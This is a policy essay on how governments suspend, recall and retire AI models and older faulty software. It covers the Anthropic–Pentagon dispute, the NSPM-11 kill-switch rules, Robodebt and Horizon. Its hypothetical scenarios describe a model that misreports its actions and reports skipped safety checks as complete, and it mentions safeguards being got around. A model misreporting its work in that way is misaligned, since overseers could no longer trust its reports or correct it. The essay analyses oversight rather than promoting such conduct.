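Chinese regulators have been able to suspend AI services since August 2023, when the country's interim measures on generative AI took effect. A provider that discovers illegal content in its model's output must stop generating it, correct the problem by retraining the model or by other means, and report to the authorities. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the violation, or if the case is serious.

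This is a legal duty to patch, backed by the power to order withdrawal, and it clearly covers a model already in use. How that power is used depends heavily on what a government counts as a hazard. Illegal content in China includes political speech the authorities prohibit, so a regulator could suspend a model for producing such speech as well as for being dangerous.

The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, not to models that a company uses only internally. Suspending a Chinese developer's service at home would not affect copies of its open-weight models downloaded abroad. Regulators can have a foreign service blocked in China but cannot make its developer withdraw it elsewhere.

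### The argument over a recall statute

Two days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking for a government power similar to the one the letter used. He wanted qualified third parties to conduct mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He argued that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if the tests showed unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the shutdown, Anthropic argued that the letter failed these conditions because the process behind it was not transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts.

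Worries about favouritism were reasonable. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the company was fighting the designation in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that officials acted out of hostility, and they maintained that no other company's model was as dangerous. But Commerce had not published a standard for checking that claim.

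Others put some of the blame on Anthropic. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, accused Amodei of bringing the order on himself through "fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls but still saw the letter as a serious escalation in the politicisation of AI, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. On this view, a statute would make matters worse because it would give officials a permanent and respectable way to punish companies they dislike.

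Favouritism is a real danger if the statute is vague, and a phrase such as "unacceptable risks" leaves plenty of room for it. But without a statute, the government still has the power it used in June, when it acted by private letter with no published standard. A law could at least require written reasons within days and a quick hearing before a judge. Companies could then compare their treatment with that of their competitors.

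Amodei's proposal also leaves a gap. Testing before release helps decide whether to allow a launch, but Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards after it went on sale. A recall statute would need to allow action on new evidence before a full assessment was complete. The EU's interim measures are the nearest existing example. They allow an urgent order on preliminary findings, but only if the developer appears to have broken a rule. A better test would be how dangerous the model is, regardless of who was at fault.

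### Allies who lost access

The June order also shut out governments and companies in allied countries, which had no say in it. Some had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Within two days the European Commission warned that US controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). It was also assessing the practical consequences (Income Magazine, *Comisia Europeană analizează efectele deciziei Anthropic*). Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and a presidential candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight".

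The US government takes the same risk seriously when it is the customer. In a memorandum issued a week before the letter, the president told national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable or alter an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. Just Security points out that Washington then made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum was meant to stop companies from doing to US agencies.

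If a model disappears without warning and an ally's experts never see the evidence, it hardly matters to that ally whether the hazard was real. The US government could reduce this problem during a recall by sharing its findings with allied testing bodies and letting approved hospitals or security agencies keep access, much as it let selected US organisations return to Mythos 5 first. Otherwise, allies have a good reason to choose models whose weights they can hold themselves. Each government that does so protects itself from Washington's decisions, but it also adds a copy that a later recall might not reach, even if that recall is justified.

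### Bills before Congress

In late 2026 the most prominent new proposal was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year would cost up to about $91 million, roughly 1% of the largest fine the EU could impose on Alphabet. A big developer might pay rather than comply, unless the board could count many violations at once.

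The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology over a network. That would remove the main legal doubt about applying the June letter to users abroad, provided the models themselves were subject to export controls. Commerce could still act by private letter, so the complaint about favouritism would remain. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would require companies to keep the ability to suspend their models, which would make an order from any authority easier to carry out.

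Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Concern about AI and data centres played a part in the election, according to voter surveys cited in Uuk's newsletter.

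## Recalling a model that a government runs

A government can threaten a company with fines or prosecution to make it withdraw a model. When the government runs the model itself, someone inside the state has to decide to stop using it. How much the developer can help depends on whose machines the model runs on.

### Hosted, installed and state-built models

Many public bodies use hosted models. Like any other customer, an agency can stop its own staff from using the model, but only the host can patch it or shut it down fully. The host may notice suspicious requests if the contract lets it monitor them, while the agency sees the consequences, such as when it has refused a benefit to someone entitled to it.

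A government can also install a company's model on its own network, as Los Alamos did with OpenAI's o3. The agency, or a contractor that runs the platform for it, can then switch the model off without asking the developer. The developer can write a patch but can't install it or monitor the model's use.

Some governments build a model themselves or adapt one they have downloaded. They then have all the powers that a private developer has over a model it hosts, as long as they employ engineers who understand the model. If contractors built it and have since left, the government can still switch it off but may struggle to repair it.

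State-built models can also spread within a government. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on military and intelligence uses of AI, requires agencies to share the models they build or customise with other national security agencies where possible. It also orders exchanges for sharing them across separate secure networks. Sharing avoids duplicated work, but each agency that takes a copy may alter it. An agency recalling its own model would need to know which other agencies had copies, and the memorandum's public text doesn't require anyone to keep a list.

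| | Hosted service | Private model on a government network | Model the government built or adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it? | The host, for everyone. The agency, for its own staff | The agency, or the contractor running the platform | Each agency with a copy, or a superior who can give orders to all of them |
| Who can patch it? | The host | The developer writes the patch, and the agency tests and installs it | The agency's engineers, if it still has them |
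| Who would know it had failed? | The host may see the requests, and the agency sees the consequences | Agency and contractor staff, sometimes only those with a security clearance | Agency staff. Outsiders may not know that the model exists |

### Claude on the Pentagon's networks

A lawsuit has revealed an unusual amount about one installed model. Anthropic began working with the Pentagon in 2024 and built Claude Gov models for national security customers, who used them through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic's terms barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon later demanded the right to "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude.

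The two sides then argued in court about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that once Claude is running in a classified Pentagon environment, the company cannot access, change or disable it, or see how anyone uses it. The company also cannot run the classifiers and other monitors it uses elsewhere. According to the brief, Anthropic can influence the model only before deployment, and the government tests and approves every version before using it.

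The Pentagon feared the opposite, and a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, quoted in the brief, warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or "surreptitiously alter" Claude before or during military operations. One reason for this fear, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

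Anthropic's account is more convincing on the technical question. The company was describing its own product, but the Pentagon controlled access to the network and was well placed to point out a hidden way in. Anthropic argues that Michael's memorandum offered no factual support for one. In a parallel case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the evidence behind the government's actions against the company as "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

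But a company that can't sabotage a model remotely can't repair or withdraw it remotely either. If Anthropic discovered that a Claude Gov model was misreporting its own actions, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a corrected version, but the faulty model would keep running until the Pentagon chose to replace it or shut it down.

### The appeals court ruling

Hegseth had used a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude technology suppliers who pose a "supply chain risk". On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld his decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). According to the ruling, the law defines this as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its function. The manipulation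 can affect many stages of a product's life, including its design, operation, maintenance and retirement.

Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the operation abroad then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, therefore did not need to find a remote switch. Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter because the definition, as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

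The majority also answered Anthropic's point that it had no kill switch. It said that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using models "trapped in amber". This is a fair point about updates, because an agency that never updated to protect itself from a vendor's later decisions would soon have an outdated model without the vendor's latest safety fixes. At the hearing in May, Katsas had already told the lawyers to forget about the kill switch and consider that "the model is unpredictable" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

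Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She reasoned that because the law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and malicious functions, the word should mean something similarly subversive and deceptive. In her view, the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

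The judges' disagreement matters for safety recalls, though they were not considering one. Suppose a vendor finds that its model gives dangerously wrong answers about drug doses and releases a version that refuses such questions. This changes how the product operates and denies users a function. On the majority's reading, it could count as manipulation even if the vendor announced the change and acted only to protect patients. Withdrawing an old version might count too, because the definition mentions retirement. On Henderson's reading, an openly announced repair would not count as manipulation.

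A vendor wouldn't be excluded automatically, since the agency head must also find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. An agency that wanted the patch would have no reason to punish the vendor for it. The vendor risks exclusion when it disagrees with the agency about whether the hazard is serious, and such disagreement also makes a recall hardest to arrange.

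Henderson's reading seems better. The majority is right that a model failing mid-operation is equally dangerous whatever the vendor's motive. But the majority's definition makes it hard to tell a repair from an attack, and agencies already had ordinary contract powers to drop a supplier they didn't trust. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The Senate report that Anthropic cites named a Russian antivirus company and two Chinese telecommunications firms.

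The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. In November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### NSPM-11 and the ban on kill switches

The president signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, while the case was pending. It requires national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on for missions, or prevent its use. The agencies must also make sure that no one can "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. They are to do this through contract clauses "or other means".

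The memorandum's wording leaves it unclear whether a vendor may have an off switch that it promises to use only with permission. Read literally, the approval condition covers only modifications, so a company must not be *able* to disable the system at all. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on the memorandum, extends the condition of prior approval to disabling and degrading. Under that version, a vendor could keep an emergency switch if an official had to authorise its use.

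The memorandum doesn't define "materially" either. Retraining a model is surely a material change. Tightening a safety classifier so that it blocks slightly more requests might be one, especially if some of those requests come from soldiers.

If a company repeatedly goes against these policies, agencies must end its contracts to the extent the law allows. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, which agency heads must report to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes contract termination as the backstop for a rule against kill switches. Since the provision refers to repeated conduct, one emergency shutdown would probably not trigger it, although the agency might have other grounds for ending the contract.

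### A vendor that finds a dangerous flaw

Suppose a developer learns on Monday that its model sometimes reports safety checks as complete when it skipped them. The developer restores an earlier version on its public service by Tuesday night. An agency also runs the model on a classified network to help plan aircraft maintenance.

The developer has to find someone at the agency who is authorised to discuss the system. The developer doesn't know whether the agency uses the model for tasks that trigger the flaw, and the agency may not be free to say. The agency's version may have been trained differently, so the agency's staff have to test for the flaw themselves. If they find it, the developer prepares a corrected version, the government tests and approves it, and the agency or its contractor installs it. If testing took three weeks, the agency would have the flawed model for most of a month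 after the flaw was discovered, compared with two days for the public.

The agency can reduce the danger before the patch arrives by taking the model off maintenance work or having a mechanic confirm every check. But these restrictions depend on the agency believing the warning and acting on it. The developer could threaten to end the contract or stop supplying new versions, but the installed copy would keep running even if the developer followed through.

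A developer can switch off a model it hosts, but if military staff depend on the model, a contract that follows NSPM-11 would forbid switching it off without approval. In a recall like that of Fable 5, the developer might have to withdraw the model from the public while keeping the hazardous version running for the military. It can do this if military users have their own servers, but if they share servers with everyone else, it may have to delay the recall or break the contract.

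The memorandum's public text doesn't require vendors to report flaws, and it sets no deadline for agencies to respond. It defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting and repairing malfunctions, but never uses the term again. A classified annex or individual contracts may add requirements for reporting and response times. Otherwise, a vendor complies whether it reports a flaw and waits or keeps quiet, and keeping quiet avoids an argument with an important customer.

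### The case for the rule

There are good reasons not to let the vendor switch off a model that a government runs. An engineer at the vendor who sees a worrying test result doesn't know whether the agency is using the model to draft a newsletter or to help direct an evacuation. Switching it off during an evacuation could kill people. Even if the flaw is real, the agency may be able to work around it for a few hours, and only the agency can judge whether that is safer than losing the model.

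An enemy could also use a remote switch to disable many military systems at once, by breaking into the vendor's systems or bribing one of its employees. NSPM-11 covers adversaries as well as companies, and removing the switch protects against both.

The government's lawyers also worried about how a vendor might use its position in later negotiations. Sharon Swingle, arguing for the Pentagon in May, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and supported the government in court. Anthropic doesn't dispute the government's authority over military decisions. Amodei wrote in February that the Pentagon, "not private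 companies, makes military decisions."

The rule is right to let the agency decide when to shut the model down, since a military can't reasonably depend on software that a company may turn off. But it doesn't make the agency shut the model down when it should. Contracts could require the vendor to report a serious flaw immediately and the agency to respond within a day or two, giving written reasons if it kept the model running. The agency would still make the decision, but there would be a record if it ignored the warning.

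Another part of the memorandum should make recalls easier because it directs agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. An agency with a second model ready loses much less by suspending the first.

### The budget office's duty to stop

Outside national security, US agencies have to follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A model that helps decide who receives disability benefits would normally qualify. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and they must safely discontinue any use that doesn't meet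 these requirements.

This is close to a standing recall order, and private developers in the United States have no equivalent. But the duty applies to each use rather than to the model, so if one agency finds a hazard and stops, another agency running the same model for a different purpose doesn't automatically have to stop. The duty also depends on whether the agency has followed the required practices. An agency could follow them all and still miss a dangerous flaw, although proper monitoring should make that less likely.

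An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system only if the officer finds in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency has to report its waivers to OMB and publish a summary of them.

The first ground for a waiver makes sense, because whatever replaces a flawed fraud detector might be worse. The second is harder to defend, because the more essential work an agency hands over to a model, the more easily it can justify a waiver. The officer who decides also works for the agency that wants to keep the model. OMB can object, but it belongs to the same administration.

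M-25-21 doesn't cover national security systems. NSPM-11 ordered a separate policy for those within 90 days, by early September 2026, and required its drafters to stay as close as possible to rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". That qualifier leaves them free to drop the duty to stop, which military commanders would probably find the most inconvenient part.

### Inspectors, courts and Congress

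Large US agencies have inspectors general, who can demand documents, investigate complaints and report to Congress. They can expose a hazardous model but can't order anyone to switch it off. The defence secretary can block an inspector's investigation to protect sensitive operations or intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did in January 2025 with the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

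A court can order an agency to stop using a model, but only if someone with the right to sue brings a case. A person wrongly flagged by a secret model may never learn that the model exists. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign intelligence surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government was about to monitor them. NSPM-11 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

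Judges are also reluctant to interfere with military decisions. In April 2026 the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against the problem of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. People asking a court to take a model away from the military would face the same reluctance, unless they could show much more serious harm than lost revenue.

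Congress has the strongest power, because it can forbid an agency to spend money on a system. In 2003 it did this to Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining project that had alarmed the public. A funding ban can cover every copy an agency runs, whoever built the model. But passing one usually takes months, and the president can veto it. Members also have to know about the hazard, and if the model is classified, the only ones who know may be a few committee members who can't discuss it publicly.

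Each of these bodies can make it harder for an agency to keep running a model once outsiders know it is dangerous. None is likely to act within days of a discovery, so a fast recall still depends on the agency.

### The AI Act's national security exclusion

The EU AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so any power to recall such a system has to come from national law.

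The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A defence ministry's targeting software is outside the Act, but if the police borrow it for ordinary law enforcement, the Act covers that use. The Act also covers a system that a company sells to both armies and hospitals.

The exclusion refers to AI systems and doesn't mention general-purpose models. On the most natural reading, a developer that sells a model across Europe must still follow the rules for such models even if one of its customers is an army. The European Commission could therefore seek the recall of a commercial model with a dangerous flaw, and would consider the recall complete even if a defence ministry kept using its own installed copy.

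The Act gives police forces, immigration services and welfare offices no general exemption, but it lets each member state decide how far its regulators can fine public authorities. In a country that rules out such fines, a regulator has less leverage over a welfare office than over a bank using the same model.

### When the operator is also the regulator

Under NSPM-11, the NSA helps write the methods for testing AI in national security systems, and as an intelligence agency it also has its own uses for AI. In June 2026 it helped decide whether Anthropic's repairs to Fable 5 were good enough, a decision the company could have contested in public. If the NSA built a model for itself, no outside company would be in a position to contest its judgment of that model.

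There are practical reasons for an agency to judge its own classified model. Few organisations have people who understand both frontier models and secret operations, and giving the model to more evaluators creates more chances for a leak. But the agency has an interest in keeping its model, and admitting that the model failed may embarrass the officials who approved it.

A government can separate these roles without sharing secrets with outsiders. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found serious failings in how the Ministry of Defence and its contractors had managed the aircraft's safety, and called for an independent regulator. In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the ministry but independent of the commands that fly military aircraft.

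A similar body for AI could have staff with security clearances, access to every model the military runs and the power to suspend one. It could also keep the list of copies that is now missing and pass a vendor's warning to every unit that had the model. But it would still answer to the same minister as the operators, so it would be much better at catching a flaw a unit had overlooked than one the minister wanted to hide.

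## How governments have retired faulty software

Governments used harmful software long before they used large language models, and inquiries and courts have since established who knew about the faults and when. Australia, Michigan and the United Kingdom were slow to stop systems that caused people to be wrongly accused of owing or stealing money. In two other cases, the US government ordered a supplier's product removed from its own systems, which is closer to recalling a model that an agency has installed.

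### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services designed Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the official inquiry by the financial regulator APRA. Averaging spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight.

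Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of work and claims benefits only in the other six, when she earns nothing. Averaging that income over the year assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she truthfully reported no income. The scheme would then treat some of her benefits as a debt.

Government lawyers had warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that this method might be unlawful. The scheme was drawing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, wrote in her preface that she found it remarkable how little interest there had been in whether the scheme was legal (reproduced in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023).

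Ministers or senior officials could have stopped Robodebt at any time, but tribunals could only settle individual debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases. The department didn't appeal, which avoided a binding ruling from a higher court, and it kept averaging other people's incomes. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it to zero, leaving the court little to decide. The government conceded in a second case, Deanna Amato's, that November.

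*Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for a royal commission, estimates that the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based on income averaging.

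### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a system that private contractors had built. MiDAS compared what claimants and their employers had reported and sent the claimant a questionnaire if the two differed. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could issue a fraud finding without any employee reviewing the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

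Claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and the Michigan agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August, about 22 months after it started. It later reviewed more than 22,000 of these findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. The usual estimate is that the state falsely accused about 40,000 people.

The agency kept MiDAS for processing claims but no longer let it decide on its own that someone had committed fraud. For an AI model, this would count as a restriction rather than a retirement. Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Supreme Court confirmed only in July 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million that October.

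### Horizon

The British government owns the Post Office, but the company that became part of Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting software introduced in Post Office branches in 1999. When bugs made a branch look short of money, the Post Office demanded the difference from the self-employed sub-postmaster who ran it. It also prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, about 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office itself.

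Alan Bates, a sub-postmaster in Wales, reported problems with Horizon in 2000. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. In July 2013 Second Sight, investigators working for the Post Office, reported two defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office's managers could have stopped using Horizon data against sub-postmasters after any of these reports, and ministers could have replaced the managers.

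Prosecutions ended by about 2015, but the Post Office kept defending the software until 555 sub-postmasters won in the High Court in December 2019. The judge, Peter Fraser, ruled that the original version was "not remotely robust". Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, found in the first volume of its report in July 2025 that staff at both the Post Office and Fujitsu had known, or should have known, that the software could make errors. He estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

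Horizon was still running in branches when that volume came out. Fujitsu had patched it repeatedly, and Fraser considered the version in use since 2017 far more reliable than the original. The patches may have been an adequate technical remedy, but they did not help people already convicted on evidence from the old version. Parliament had to overturn most of those convictions by statute in May 2024.

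### SyRI

The Dutch government's SyRI system combined tax, benefit, housing and other records to flag people who might be committing fraud. Cities had used it in a handful of projects, mainly in poor neighbourhoods, by the time civil rights organisations sued the state in March 2018. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had not disclosed how the system assessed risk, so neither the public nor the people it flagged could check the results. The ruling ended SyRI nationwide, and the government did not appeal.

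Dutch law let the organisations sue on behalf of the public, so they didn't have to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged. This helps explain why one case stopped the whole system, although it took almost two years. SyRI was also a small programme that few officials depended on. During the same period, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded childcare benefits back from tens of thousands of parents, and that scandal went on for years before the government resigned over it in January 2021.

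### The Kaspersky directive

On 13 September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and officials feared that Russian intelligence might exploit this access. They didn't have to prove that it had, because the law cited in Department of Homeland Security (2017) allows binding directives against a "known or reasonably suspected" security threat.

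Agencies had 30 days to find Kaspersky products on their systems and 60 days to plan their removal. The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017) describes the last step as implementing the plans within 90 days. The law firm Thompson Hine (2017) reads it as *beginning* removal at 90 days unless the department directed otherwise. On that reading, no agency had to finish by a particular date.

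The search went quickly. That November, a Homeland Security official told Congress that most agencies had reported back and about 15% of them had found Kaspersky products. Agencies could replace these with other antivirus programs. Kaspersky sued, but the courts rejected its case in 2018.

Security Affairs' *Kaspersky Lab solutions banned from US government agencies* notes that the order also did not apply to military networks. It left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, which would have been much harder to find. A broader federal ban became law that December. In 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky from selling any antivirus or cybersecurity products in the United States, this time without exceptions, according to CISA's *BOD 17-01*.

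### Removing Claude

President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February 2026, about an hour before a Pentagon deadline for the company to give up its contract restrictions (Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026)). The order came from the dispute over those restrictions, not from a newly discovered hazard, but agencies still had to find where they used a model, replace it and confirm that it was gone, which is much of the work of a recall.

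Civilian agencies could move quickly. The same day, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for the whole government, ended a 2025 deal that had made Claude available to all three branches, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). By Monday, the State, Treasury and Health departments said they had stopped using Anthropic's products (Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*). Thousands of Health Department employees had a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, an agency leader told The Hill.

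The Pentagon had a harder job because Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on its classified systems (CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). The military was using Claude in the war with Iran, mainly to sift through intelligence reports. OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban, according to Scientific American, but on 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Operators had to reconfigure the data going into the models, rework how they shared data with intelligence agencies and check that the replacements performed as expected (Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand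 to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*).

A Pentagon memo of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to phase out their use of Anthropic's products, starting with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The memo also allowed exemptions for mission-critical work that had no viable alternative, provided the agency submitted a plan for reducing the risk. In a safety recall, these exemptions would conflict with the rule to start with the most critical systems, because the systems where a faulty model could do the most damage might also be the ones that kept it longest.

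The deadline then slipped from 27 August, six months after the first announcement, to 2 September under the March memo and 29 September under a nearly identical memo of 2 April, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force didn't issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a formal notice to find every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August. Some contractors had heard earlier. In April the defence company General Atomics passed the Pentagon's demand on to its own suppliers in its *GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic* (2026).

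Two courts ruled differently on the government's actions against Anthropic. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California halted the president's ban (CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*), and GSA restored Claude to its services. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's separate designation of Anthropic, so the military went on removing Claude while civilian agencies could buy it again. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Even the Pentagon's NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos. When Lin ruled for Anthropic again on 27 August, she cited the government's use of Mythos as a reason to doubt that its security concerns were sincere.

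On 10 September Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's move off Anthropic's models was about 90% complete and would finish by the end of the month. Work on Maven, a military data platform from the contractor Palantir, had moved months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

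The removal probably came close to meeting its final deadline, about seven months after the order. But Michael and Sankar both had reasons to present it as a success, and Michael did not explain how the Pentagon arrived at 90%. In June, by comparison, Anthropic and AWS had shut off Fable 5 within five hours.

### Why stopping takes so long

| System | Who could stop it | When someone raised the alarm | When the harmful use ended | People harmed |
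|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Ministers and senior officials | Late 2014 inside government, 2016 in public | November 2019 | About 433,000 to more than 500,000 |
| MiDAS | The agency's leaders and the governor | By April 2015 | August 2015 | About 40,000 |
| Horizon | The Post Office's managers, or ministers as its owners | 2000 | Prosecutions ended by about 2015 | About 10,000 eligible for compensation |
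| SyRI | Ministers or the courts | By March 2018 | February 2020 | No reliable count |
| Kaspersky products | Homeland Security, for civilian agencies | By July 2017, when GSA took Kaspersky off its list of approved vendors | Agencies were to begin removal by December 2017 | No public count |
| Claude at the Pentagon | The defence secretary | Not a safety fault | Around the end of September 2026 | No known harm from the delay |

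Governments are sometimes slow to retire software because nobody knows where it is. This was a problem with Claude. Software companies often build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that an application it bought sends requests to Claude. The Kaspersky directive shows that agencies can search their own machines for branded products in about a month, but it excluded embedded code, which is harder to find. A missing inventory can't explain the delays with Robodebt or MiDAS, because each agency knew where its own system was.

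The lack of a substitute also explains only some of the delay. It slowed the Pentagon, where Michael called relying on a single model a mistake. Civilian agencies that had other chatbots stopped using the model within days. But Australia and Michigan had a substitute all along, because staff could have checked the evidence before accusing anyone, although this would have been slower and recovered less money.

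Depending on a supplier can delay a recall. The Post Office needed Fujitsu both to run Horizon and to explain its errors, and Fujitsu's engineers gave evidence in prosecutions. Admitting that the software was unreliable would have hurt both companies. The Pentagon also depended heavily on Anthropic, and required it to keep supplying Claude during the phase-out. But the Pentagon could turn to several competitors, and it left Anthropic within months. A supplier therefore seems most likely to delay a recall when it is also the main source of evidence about the fault.

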